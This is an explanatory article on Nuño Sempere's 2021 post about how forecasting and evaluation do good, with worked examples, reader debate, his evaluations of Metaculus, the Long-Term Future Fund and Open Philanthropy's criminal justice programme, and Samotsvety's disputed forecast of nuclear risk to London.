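# Nuño Sempere's "Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation"

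## What Sempere proposed in 2021 and how readers replied

On 25 November 2021, Nuño Sempere published *Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. A pathway to impact, also called a theory of change, is the chain of causes by which someone expects a piece of work to lead to a good outcome. Sempere drew such chains for forecasting and evaluation. Forecasting here means giving explicit probabilities for future events, which anyone can later check against what happened. Evaluation means judging, often with numbers, how much good a project, grant or organisation does.

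In 2021, Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit that Ozzie Gooen had started in 2019. The two of them were its only members. According to his page *Forecasting* (2022), Sempere also wrote a monthly newsletter on forecasting and belonged to a forecasting group, Samotsvety. QURI's *What we will do* describes the institute's field as "systematic practices to specify and estimate the most important parameters" for important decisions. Up to June 2022, QURI received grants of a little over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, both philanthropic funders, according to the EA Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. QURI stopped new research in June 2026, when Gooen left for Google DeepMind (Gooen, 2026, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*).

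Sempere wrote the post while QURI was working on its strategy, because he thought it would help to write down how forecasts and evaluations might do good. He told readers that their comments might change what QURI worked on in the coming year. He also cautioned that these were his views "after thinking about this for a few days". The text takes about two minutes to read, and most of the content is in two diagrams.

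### The diagrams

One diagram covers forecasting and the other evaluation. Sempere drew both in Excalidraw, a sketching program, and put his guess at the main pathways in bold, so that a reader could reject his ranking and still accept the rest of the diagram. He expected most of the benefit to come from the clearer thinking that drawing the diagrams requires. He also hoped they would make QURI's assumptions easier for outsiders to see and therefore to criticise, and that other organisations might borrow them. He had in mind Metaculus, a public website that combines many people's forecasts, and people considering commissioning an evaluation.

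In a comment a minute after publication, Sempere added diagrams for software and for QURI as a whole, and said he was much less satisfied with them. He found the software diagram too abstract, so he drew another for a single product, Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts from many platforms that he had introduced that March. (Gooen wrote in 2026 that Metaforecast had not worked for some time and that QURI would formally end it.) He thought QURI's pathway was just the sum of the pathways of its separate activities, with some adjustment for things like mentorship, coordination and help with funding.

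Gooen, who had seen an earlier version, commented on the post the same evening. Many of the pieces seemed right to him, and he said the exercise had helped the two of them agree. He was less sure that anybody else would get through the diagrams. He would have preferred a left-to-right flow, perhaps 30% fewer nodes and straighter arrows, but he granted that these changes would have been a lot of work when they both had plenty else to do. His more serious complaint was that some of the choices about causal paths "feel fairly ad-hoc, even though they make sense in isolation". He thought the diagrams could help a few people grasp the main factors but would be hard to use for winning broad agreement.

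That complaint applies to more than the layout. An arrow could plausibly join almost any two boxes in a diagram like this, and the more interesting question is how much of the benefit comes through each arrow. Sempere ranks the pathways in his text but gives no sizes or probabilities for them, which is a little surprising from an institute for quantified uncertainty, though consistent with the few days he had spent on it.

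The post's score fell from 16 to 8 on the evening it appeared. Sempere asked why, but nobody who had voted it down explained. The post ended at 30 points. One commenter, MichaelA, who had asked on the forum the year before whether research organisations should make theory of change diagrams, found the post useful partly as an example of one.

### How a forecast is supposed to do good

Sempere names two main pathways to impact for forecasting. Forecasts can influence decisions, and forecasting can identify people who are good at it, "allowing them to go on to do valuable stuff in the world".

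For a forecast to influence a decision, it has to reach someone whose choice depends on the probability, before that person has chosen. Sempere works through no case, so here is an illustration that is not his. A funder is considering a grant of $100,000. The grant will yield $150,000 of value if a certain event happens, say the passing of a bill, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of the event is *p*, the expected net value is

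$150,000 × *p* − $100,000,

which is above zero only when *p* is above two thirds. The funder's own estimate is 70%. At that figure the grant comes out $5,000 ahead on average, and the funder means to make it.

Suppose a forecasting team now reports 90%. The grant's expected gain rises to $35,000, but the funder was going to make the grant anyway, so the forecast changes nothing. Had the team reported 60%, the grant would have had an expected loss. The funder would have kept its money, and the forecast would have saved it $10,000 in expectation. Only the ten-point drop is valuable here, even though the rise is twice as large, because only the drop crosses the two-thirds threshold. Forecasters use the term "decision relevance" for how directly an answer could change what somebody does.

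The funder can also work out what to pay for the forecast before knowing the result. Suppose the team will report either 90% or 60%, and the funder's 70% is a fair starting point. The chance of a 90% forecast must then be one third, and the chance of a 60% forecast two thirds, because those weights average to 70%. The forecast saves $10,000 two times in three and nothing otherwise, so it is worth about $6,700. If the team charges $8,000, the forecast costs more than it is expected to save, however good the forecasters are.

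All of this assumes that the team's probabilities can be trusted. The usual test is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 60% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance will happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on questions whose answers wouldn't affect anyone's decisions.

A public record of scored predictions identifies good forecasters, who can then take on other work where judgement matters. This does not depend on anyone using a particular forecast, and the questions may be trivial, since their purpose is to sort people. It assumes that skill at answering well-defined questions carries over to other work, which Sempere does not argue for in the post.

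The commenter MaxRa raised a similar problem by asking how different forecasting on given questions is from the skill of creating new ones. MaxRa was increasingly impressed by people who came up with important questions that others would not have thought of. Sempere answered that the two skills seemed similar, because both draw on finding one's way in an unfamiliar field. He also suggested that experts in a field, even badly calibrated ones, could pose the questions and forecasters could answer them, though he said he had not thought about it much. In the grant example, this division of labour would leave the harder half of the work with the experts, because somebody has to notice that the grant depends on this bill before any forecaster can help. Another commenter, brb243, had a related worry about forecasting sites, and thought the key was to move their users towards topics that matter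 to EA while keeping the sites popular.

Sempere also lists two secondary pathways. Forecasting expertise that outsiders can recognise might improve how a whole community thinks, and so might individual forecasters within it. Misha Yagudin, a fellow member of Samotsvety, gave himself as a small example in the comments, writing that about six months of forecasting had made him less deferential to community consensus.

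### Forecasts inside institutions

Doubts about forecasting came up in the comments, where Sempere himself raised one of the strongest. His post raises no particular doubt about it.

MaxRa asked whether Sempere would count a change in "governance culture" as part of the potential impact. The hope was that Metaculus and similar sites would succeed so clearly that government bodies would start making checkable probabilistic predictions about their important projects. Sempere was fairly sceptical about this for national governments. He thought the base rate of success was low in the United States in particular, because people had been trying since at least 1964 and had mostly failed.

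He did not say what happened in 1964, but the year fits an essay by Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) took up phrases that intelligence officers use every day, such as "almost certainly a military airfield", and wanted each to stand for a range of probabilities. In his table, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. By then he had campaigned unsuccessfully for fourteen years to get the CIA to adopt a common vocabulary, according to Heard (2019) in a review of Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance*. Kent called his opponents "poets", and according to Heard they mostly prevailed until the end of the century.

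The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, made the best-documented attempt in between. According to Marchio (2014), *If the Weatherman Can*, the agency's analysts began printing percentages beside their judgements in January 1976, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of those who answered liked the percentages and few liked the letters, but only 128 replied, so the result may overstate the experiment's popularity. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main series of reports. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably a couple of years longer.

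Marchio found no definitive reason why it ended. He counts the departure of the officials who had pushed for it among the most important factors. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, left in January 1977, and Samuel Wilson, the agency's director, left seven months later. Demand was also lower than the survey had suggested. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 study mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

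This history supports Sempere's view well for the twentieth century but less well afterwards. According to Heard, vocabularies of probability spread through the American intelligence agencies after they adopted common analytic standards in 2007, and the table Kent could not get into the back of each National Intelligence Estimate is now routine there. QURI was also more hopeful than Sempere, its researcher. In its statement of purpose, it conceded recent setbacks but rejected the idea that governments' decision making was hopeless, and it counted more effective governmental bodies among the things that would make society resilient.

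Still, a probability can be published without anyone acting on it. Heard, the pen name of a CIA officer, retells how advisers gave President Obama differing estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama concluded that it was "fifty-fifty". Friedman objects that the estimates together came to about two thirds. But Obama ordered the raid, and a higher probability would only have strengthened the case for it, so Friedman's figure would not have changed the decision, as with the 90% report to the funder. Heard thinks Friedman is too optimistic about how much better estimates affect decisions. Policymakers also have to consider prior commitments, domestic politics and rivals within government, so a careful estimate can help them without settling the decision.

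Another reader, joshcmorrison, suggested getting around reluctant officials by writing forecasts into rules. If a forecasting system built up a good enough record, an institution could bind itself to act whenever the system's probability passed a set level. For example, he said, the US Food and Drug Administration could authorise any drug to which a reliable forecaster gave more than a 95% probability of licensure, or of some underlying fact such as efficacy. He thought contract arbitration might be another use.

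Sempere himself saw the main difficulty, which is that people have a reason to game a forecast once an important outcome depends on it. A system that was reliable when nothing depended on it may then stop being so. A drug company, for example, would gain a great deal from moving a forecast from 93% to 96%. The choice of question matters too. If the forecast is about licensure, and a high forecast leads to licensure, forecasters can be right merely by agreeing with one another. A forecast about efficacy avoids this circularity, but somebody still has to run the trial that shows whether the forecasters were right, and part of the attraction was to act before the ordinary process had finished.

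His other, looser idea was an analogy with the brain. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain perceives by predicting what the senses will report and correcting its errors, and that it acts by much the same mechanism. He suggested that a government with detailed and reliable public forecasts could likewise choose policies for their effect on the forecasts, without waiting years for the outcomes. Gaming would be at least as great a danger here. Sempere replied that he had no immediate answer and that the forum could use more comments like this one.

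### Evaluation, and the doubts in the post

Sempere was more worried about evaluation from the start. He thinks evaluations do good by finding faults or things to improve, and by systematically assessing what people had previously judged by intuition. This can lead to better execution, where people do a better job on a project they had already chosen, or better prioritisation, where money or labour moves towards better projects as people learn to tell the options apart.

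Evaluation can do good if an evaluator criticises a project and the people running it fix the fault. Sempere warned that "in practice this might not materialize", and concluded that prioritisation might matter more. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that the two routes depend on different people. Criticism improves a project only if its staff accept an outsider's judgement of their work and find the time and skill to change it. A funder who reads the same evaluation needs only to send the next grant elsewhere. Prioritisation could also bring larger gains if the evaluator can identify the best project on a funder's list, which may be several times as good as the average one, whereas fixing a fault might make a project a tenth better.

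His main fear, which concerned that condition, was of people taking noisy evaluations too seriously and "outsourcing too much of their thinking to imperfect evaluators". An evaluation is noisy when its result could easily have come out very differently, and he had some experience of this. In March of the same year, he had tried to estimate the value of ten prize-winning forum posts in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021). His estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, and he advised readers not to take them too seriously, though he maintained that they still seemed useful for comparing projects. A month before the pathways post, he had tried to do the same for the value of questions on Metaculus.

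The fear and the hope concern the same pathway, although Sempere does not connect them. Evaluations affect funding only if funders trust them, but the more funders trust a noisy evaluation, the more money they will misdirect. Someone who ranks fifty projects by rough estimates and funds the top one will quite often have picked the project whose estimate was most inflated by error. Criticism is safer in this respect, since the people who run a project can usually tell when an evaluator has misunderstood it. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency raised much the same objection to their percentages in the 1970s. Marchio reports that several warned that a number could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch could justify.

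Sempere was less worried that people would ignore evaluations. He wrote that lack of buy-in didn't seem to be much of a problem in EA, because readers had received some of his evaluations fairly warmly and funders seemed keen to pay for more. Scores on the forum support his claim about readers. In its list of QURI posts, his review of past Long-Term Future Fund grantees and his shallow evaluations of longtermist organisations, both from June 2021, have 194 and 193 points, more than six times the score of the pathways post.

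Linch, another forum user, quoted this passage in January 2022 and answered that it did not seem like much evidence. Linch suggested that funders might pay for evaluations on the off chance that one proves useful or, worse, because paying for them looks good. Either motive would explain the keenness Sempere had observed, even if funders gave too little attention to the results and were too slow to change course. Sempere did not reply. The objection is strong because he relied on funders' approval and payments as evidence, while his preferred pathway requires someone to move money or labour after reading an evaluation. He needed an example of a grant that a funder had enlarged, cut or refused because of an evaluation, and the post does not contain one.

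## Three evaluations by Sempere and what came of them

Sempere's own evaluations are an obvious place to look for such a grant. Three covered organisations that could have changed course afterwards: Metaculus, the Long-Term Future Fund (which pays for projects meant to improve the long-run future) and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He published the first two in 2021, before the pathways post, and the third in June 2022.

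### What a Metaculus question is worth

In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (October 2021), Sempere thought it fair to ask what Metaculus's questions achieved, because the platform had received grants from EA funders in 2019 and 2020. He suspected that many of the questions had no effect on anyone's decisions.

He drew 200 questions at random and scored each on three scales. Decision relevance ran from 0, if the question would almost certainly change nothing, to 4, if somebody would read the forecast and act differently. Fit for forecasters ran from 1 to 4, and questions scored low if financial markets or trusted experts already covered the subject. Scope ran from 0.5, for a detail of one organisation, to 5, for matters affecting many nations. He then multiplied the three scores, so a question with no decision relevance scored zero however important its subject. The highest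 possible score was 4 × 4 × 5 = 80.

Sempere judged that most of the questions did not directly influence decisions. Some were too narrow to matter, such as the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others, such as whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070, concerned events so large that he thought no reader could affect them. He thought small organisations were easier to influence than large ones, but that the questions relevant to their decisions were small in scope. The best questions, he thought, might be ones that a small organisation cared about and whose answers it would heed or, if Metaculus's audience grew, large questions that changed small decisions for many people.

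One commenter thought Sempere was wrong to dismiss events that nobody can influence, because a map is more useful if it marks the booby traps, even for a traveller who can't disarm them. This seems right. The funder in the earlier example had no power over the bill but still needed to know whether it would pass.

Sempere then put a price on the questions:

$2,000 × 10 × (1,818 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.8 = $227,250

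Ten questions in the sample had the full 80 points, and he supposed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each were worth $2,000 a year. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with more than ten predictions, about nine times as many as he had sampled, so the whole site should have had about 91 such questions, worth $181,800 a year. He also assumed that these questions supplied 80% of the total value, so he divided by 0.8 and rounded the total to $225,000 a year.

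The ratings of the 200 questions affect this estimate only through the number of top questions, which was ten. The $2,000 is a guess, and the total is proportional to it, so at $200 a question the total would be about $22,700 a year. Sampling variation matters less. Another random sample might easily have contained six top questions or fifteen, which would have given about $136,000 or $341,000.

Sempere acknowledged most of this. He called the work rough and some of his ratings idiosyncratic, and he said in the comments that the total could be too high, particularly if nobody changed any decisions because of Metaculus. One commenter thought the scores should be added because the scales looked logarithmic, but found that adding them hardly changed the top half of the ranking. A more useful suggestion was to ask people whether Metaculus questions had ever changed their decisions, since the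 answers would have given him some evidence for the $2,000.

The sum also leaves out forecasting's other main pathway, finding good forecasters. Another commenter pointed out that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had sought out Metaculus forecasters in its current hiring round. Nobody in the discussion offered as definite an example of the forecasting questions themselves changing what an organisation did.

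Sempere proposed that the EA community estimate the value of Metaculus's questions every year and pay Metaculus in proportion to that value. This would have been a very direct form of prioritisation. There is no record that any funder paid Metaculus this way, or that Metaculus changed its questions in response to the proposal. By 2026, critics were disputing the worth of philanthropic grants to Metaculus.

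### The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

Four months before the Metaculus estimate, Sempere followed Gooen's suggestion to look into what had become of the people and projects that the Long-Term Future Fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019 (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each one on Google, the EA Forum and the related forum LessWrong, and generally did not contact anyone. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

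| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale or something similarly valuable. For example, Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere classed the grant as more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he considered the real question.

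He described the overall result as a 30 to 40% success rate, which is a little hard to reconcile with his own table. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Excluding the six grants he could find little about raises the rate to 11 of 17, or 65%. Those six matter a good deal, because they had the largest share of the money, and when he followed up with some of the grantees who had little visible output, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

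Readers disagreed about what the fund should learn from the table. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another noticed that grants had beaten, met and missed expectations in nearly equal numbers, and concluded that the fund's expectations had been well calibrated. But a grant can beat low expectations and still achieve little, and one commenter pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of all the good done. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories, and counted the lack of an estimate of total value among the weakest parts of the post.

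A fund manager, answering the forum question *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, suggested, for example, examining past grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely. The results could settle whether the fund should require broad agreement among its managers or pay for anything that one of them was excited about. Sempere was working from public information, so he could not have run that test.

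The most useful version of his review may be the private one, which assessed the grants one by one and gave his reasons. He kept it private because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and because his judgements were speculative enough that some would be wrong. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, some of whom said they found it "at least somewhat useful". Donors saw only the totals and two worked examples, which would not have helped them much in choosing between grantees.

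The fund's side was welcoming in public. The executive director of EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, thanked Sempere and encouraged more people to review its work. When another reader asked about paying for independent evaluations, a reply from the fund's side suggested $2,000 for any evaluation that scored more than 120 points on the forum, regardless of its conclusions. Sempere may have had these responses in mind five months later when he wrote that funders seemed keen to pay for evaluations, the claim Linch objected to.

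There is no record of the review changing any grant. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) describes what had changed at the fund since she joined in 2020 and does not mention the review. The largest change she pushed for as chair was to accept applications at any time, an idea she credited to Gooen. The fund grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and its managers were overwhelmed. She stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants and let some grantees go unreported altogether. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants that the public could not see. Bergal defended this as a way to reach better grants, but it made a review like Sempere's harder to repeat. She listed Robert Miles among the fund's great grants, which agrees with Sempere's rating, though she could easily have reached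 that view independently.

Some years after the review, a forum user complained that nobody assessed grants after making them, and was surprised to learn from a reply that the review existed.

### Criminal justice reform

Sempere's most widely read evaluation of a funder's spending came too late to influence the main decision. Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021. In 2019 it wrote that the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, were becoming hard to beat. At the end of 2021 it turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to last three and a half years. In its announcement, *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Open Philanthropy explained that global aid charities offered more good per dollar, and that it had been discussing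 a different structure for more than a year. Sempere (2022) made much the same comparison the following June, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*.

Sempere knew this, and complained that it had taken too long. To show how poor the area looked, he estimated the cost of reform per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health. He assumed that the United States had 1.5 to 2.5 million prisoners, and that a successful campaign would cut that number by 25 to 75% and bring the cut forward by 5 to 50 years. He valued sparing somebody a year in prison at 0.2 to 6 QALYs (the range extends above 1 because he allowed that prison might be worse than not being alive). He put the campaign's chance of success at 1 to 10%, the funder's share of the credit at 50 to 100%, and the cost at $2 billion to $20 billion.

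With the middle of each range, on a scale of ratios, the sum is roughly

1.9 million × 43% × 16 years × 1.1 QALYs × 3.2% × 71% ≈ 325,000 QALYs,

at a cost of about $6.3 billion, or a little over $19,000 per QALY. Sempere ran the full ranges through Squiggle, a programming language for probability distributions that QURI was developing. He got an interval from $1,300 to about $290,000, and an average of $76,000.

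The average was a mistake, as commenters soon told him. Sempere had calculated a cost per QALY for each possible outcome and averaged those costs, which gives enormous weight to the outcomes where reform achieves almost nothing. Suppose a $1,000 project is equally likely to yield 1 QALY or 100. The cost per QALY is then either $1,000 or $10, which average $505. But a funder that paid for two such projects and got one result of each kind would have spent $2,000 on 101 QALYs, about $20 each. Six days after publication, Sempere added averages calculated the second way.

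| Use of the money | Interval per QALY | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic prison reform | $1,300 to $290,000 | $8,160 |
| Closing the Rikers Island jail in New York | $200 to $19,000 | $837 |
| GiveDirectly (cash for poor households) | $160 to $2,700 | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | $90 to $800 | $245 |

Systemic reform still came out about 33 times as expensive as bednets. The two intervals do not overlap, and Sempere took this as good news for such methods, because even very uncertain estimates could show which option was better. But the estimates can show this only if the model is about right, since the intervals cover only uncertainty about the inputs. His main model left out any crime committed by released prisoners and the public money saved by holding fewer people. He listed both omissions among its weakest points, along with his unfamiliarity with the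 research.

The funder's own figures also put reform below bednets, but by a much smaller margin than Sempere's. Chloe Cockburn, who led the programme, had said in 2020 that its demonstrable value per dollar was about a quarter of that of GiveWell's top charities, though she thought the true figure was higher.

The comments on *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* show how much the gap depends on two guesses, the cost of reform and its chance of success. One commenter, who disclosed having received money from Open Philanthropy, thought that $500 million to $5 billion would have bought a 5 to 50% chance of success. These figures make reform 20 times as cost-effective, which brings the average down to about $400 per QALY, between bednets and cash. Another commenter, who had estimated the costs of policy campaigns for the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship,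 usually assumed $1 million to $1.5 million for a 10 to 50% chance of changing a policy. Sempere answered that such campaigns choose easy targets, such as tobacco taxes, while leniency towards criminals is unpopular with many voters. That explains part of the difference, but he had no data on what prison reform costs either. Another reader had doubts in the other direction, suspecting academic criminology of bias and expecting reform to increase crime.

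Open Philanthropy staff read the review before publication, and according to Gooen, one of them, Aaron Gertler, recommended publishing it. In its public reply, Open Philanthropy welcomed the criticism but disagreed with several points. Sempere had noticed a jump in grants in 2019, just after Open Philanthropy wrote that GiveWell's charities were hard to beat. He interpreted the jump as a generous parting gift, followed by another in 2021. Open Philanthropy replied that it records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the first year, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 until the spin-out. It said it had left slowly on purpose, so that future grantees and staff would trust it not to abandon them. Sempere still wondered why so many of the long grants fell in 2019, but the steady budget weakens his case for a parting gift that year.

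Sempere also proposed that Open Philanthropy improve its execution by making forecasts about its larger decisions, early enough to change them. By his account, its staff made about one prediction for every $1 million they gave away, mostly about individual grants, and used these predictions to learn afterwards. He suggested, for example, that Open Philanthropy could let trusted advisers bet on whether it would come to regret entering a field. Manifold, a prediction market company, offered to help build something similar, but there is no record that Open Philanthropy took up the idea. It did describe one change, which was to tell people at the launch of new programmes that it expected to stay for at least five years, but it attributed this to its own experience. In June 2022, it had still not decided whether to support Just Impact beyond the first $50 million, and there is no record connecting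 that decision to Sempere's review either.

Sempere's review had also suggested that grants might have been worse because Cockburn was less quantitatively inclined, and a commenter who had worked with her team objected to what they saw as speculative personal attacks. Gooen thought that criticising Open Philanthropy was risky for anyone who might later want its funding. If he was right, evaluators will tend to avoid reviewing the funders whose decisions matter most.

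### How far people trusted the numbers

In the pathways post, Sempere had worried most about people taking noisy evaluations too seriously. His criminal justice model illustrates the risk. In the first version, closing Rikers cost an average of $5,000 per QALY, against $900 for cash transfers, so a funder who trusted it would have dismissed the jail campaign as more than five times worse. Six days later the figures were $837 and $690, a gap of about a fifth, though only the method of averaging had changed.

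No funder is known to have acted on the first version, or on any of the three evaluations. Gooen, who worked with Sempere, advised readers to treat the criminal justice estimates as very uncertain and said that the review had hardly changed his view of Open Philanthropy. Some readers were less careful. In September 2022, more than two months after the correction, a forum user summarised the review as finding that reform cost a hundred times more per QALY than bednets, which is three times the corrected ratio. But the problem with funders seems to have been closer to the one Linch described, where they receive the work warmly but don't visibly change what they do.

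Sempere and QURI kept working on how to estimate value. QURI released an early version of Squiggle in August 2022. On his research page, Sempere called estimating values a major thread of his work besides forecasting. The series he collected under the title *Estimating value* includes an experiment in which EA researchers compared the value of pieces of research, and another that gathered relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants.

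## Samotsvety and Sentinel: from good forecasters to useful warnings

The 2021 post's other main pathway for forecasting is finding good forecasters who go on to do valuable things, which doesn't depend on a funder reading anything. Sempere is a test case for this pathway. He started out on two public platforms, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell (later INFER), and in 2020 he competed on CSET-Foretell in a team with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. The team became Samotsvety, named after a Soviet pop band, and later grew to about 15 members.

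Forecasting platforms usually score people with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09. CSET-Foretell used a relative version, in which a negative score means the forecaster made smaller errors than others did. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team won the 2020 season with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and the 2021 season with −3.259 against −0.889. In September 2022, its members held the top four places in the platform's all-time ranking.

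The blogger Scott Alexander spread the claim that Samotsvety was "around twice as good" as the next-best team. The claim fits an earlier version of *Team achievements*, which gives the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039. But these scores measure a team's lead over other forecasters, so doubling the lead does not halve the errors. Ordinary Brier scores from Good Judgment Open are less striking but still very good. Sempere's was 29% below the median of other forecasters, Yagudin's 33% and Lifland's 24%. When an admirer called Samotsvety by far the best team in the world, someone apparently on the team's side replied on the forum page of Sempere and Sur (2024), *Sentinel Funding Memo*, that this was "overstated" and named three rivals.

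Doing well had also made Yagudin less deferential, as he explained in his comment on Sempere's post. He had wondered why so many people on the two platforms were "so bad to terribly bad" when he was succeeding without notable effort. He considered this change a significant personal benefit. He may well have been right, but confidence earned on well-defined questions can be misplaced elsewhere, and Sempere soon had reason to wish he had been more deferential himself.

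Several members took jobs in forecasting, including at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. This does not show that they got the jobs because of the group's track record, and some already had careers in other fields. The link is clearer in Sempere's own case. According to his forum profile, he set up a profitable consultancy that made estimates for large decisions, and used the profits to start Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes. He also did a good deal of work for the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, but that work "went to waste" when the foundation collapsed.

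### Whether to leave London

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, people in EA were debating whether to leave major cities in case of a nuclear war. To inform that decision, eight forecasters, five of them from Samotsvety, estimated the risk that a person staying in London would die in a nuclear explosion over the next month (Samotsvety, 2022). They chose London because it seemed an unusually likely target and many people in EA live there.

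They broke the risk into four steps: a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, a strike on London given an exchange, a failure to get out beforehand, and death given a strike. Their combined answers were

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%,

or 24 micromorts, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours, so a month in London would cost about 10 of them in expectation. Leaving would cost more than that in lost work and hassle, the group judged, so it advised people to stay for the time being.

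The group combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. For example, Samotsvety (2022) published each forecaster's answers in its October update. Seven people put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%. Dropping 27% and 0.1% leaves five answers. Each probability *p* becomes odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.056, which converts back to a probability of 5.3%. A simple average of all seven would have been 8.2%.

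In March, dropping the extreme forecasts had a much larger effect, raising the headline estimate eightfold, though the advice would have been the same. With all eight forecasters included, the estimate was 3.1 micromorts, because one of them had put the risk at practically zero and a single value that low greatly reduces a geometric mean.

### The outside criticism

The most thorough critic was J. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear strategy at the think tank New America and had worked on arms control in the US Senate. He followed the same steps and estimated a risk about 15 times as high.

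| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| No escape beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death, given a strike | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Overall risk of death | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic's figure comes to about 160 hours of life, nearly a week. Someone who would lose 40 hours of work by going away for the month should stay if Samotsvety is right and leave if Scoblic is. (Scoblic himself added that people might reasonably wait to see whether NATO and Russian troops started fighting.)

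Some of Scoblic's objections were about the forecasters' knowledge of the field. They had justified a low starting point by citing new methods of de-escalation since the Cold War, but they linked to an article on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. His main objection was to the 18% figure. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could contain a nuclear war once it had begun, and Scoblic thought the forecasters had confidently taken a side without much argument.

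Yagudin and Sempere replied that two adjustments explained most of the gap. Their readers were alert people who would leave early, which accounted for a factor of about three. Scoblic had also relied on the researcher Luisa Rodríguez's collection of earlier estimates. The simple average of those estimates put the risk of a US-Russian exchange at 0.38% a year, while the geometric mean of the odds was 0.13%. Yagudin and Sempere thought this difference could account for another factor of 1.5 to 3.

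Scoblic largely accepted the first point for readers who had a plan and followed it. The second explains less of the disagreement than they hoped, because his probability of a nuclear exchange was only 1.6 times theirs. He based it on a 5% chance of a conventional war within a year and a 25% chance of such a war turning nuclear. Even if the two sides had agreed on the chances of an exchange and of escape, they would still have differed by a factor of 3.6 on the chance that London would be hit.

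On that step, Yagudin and Sempere argued that someone completely ignorant might divide the possibilities into an accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a wider war, and give each 25%. Scoblic answered that splitting "contained" into enough outcomes could make the wider war look as unlikely as one liked. He seems right, so the 18% has to rest on the forecasters' judgement of how frightened leaders would behave.

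Readers raised another problem under the March forecast. Lifland had written that there was perhaps a 25% chance that the estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Someone pointed out what this does to the average:

0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75

The expected loss would then be about 80 hours instead of 10, enough to change many people's decisions. Lifland decided he had been underconfident and cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%, which he thought would roughly double the estimate.

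Samotsvety's competition record helps little in choosing between these figures, because it shows skill on questions that platforms can score within months. The blogger Zvi, in *Ukraine Post #8*, called scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless" for the risk of nuclear war. No nuclear weapon hit London, but that was more than 99.9% likely on both Scoblic's figures and Samotsvety's, so it is little evidence for either over the other.

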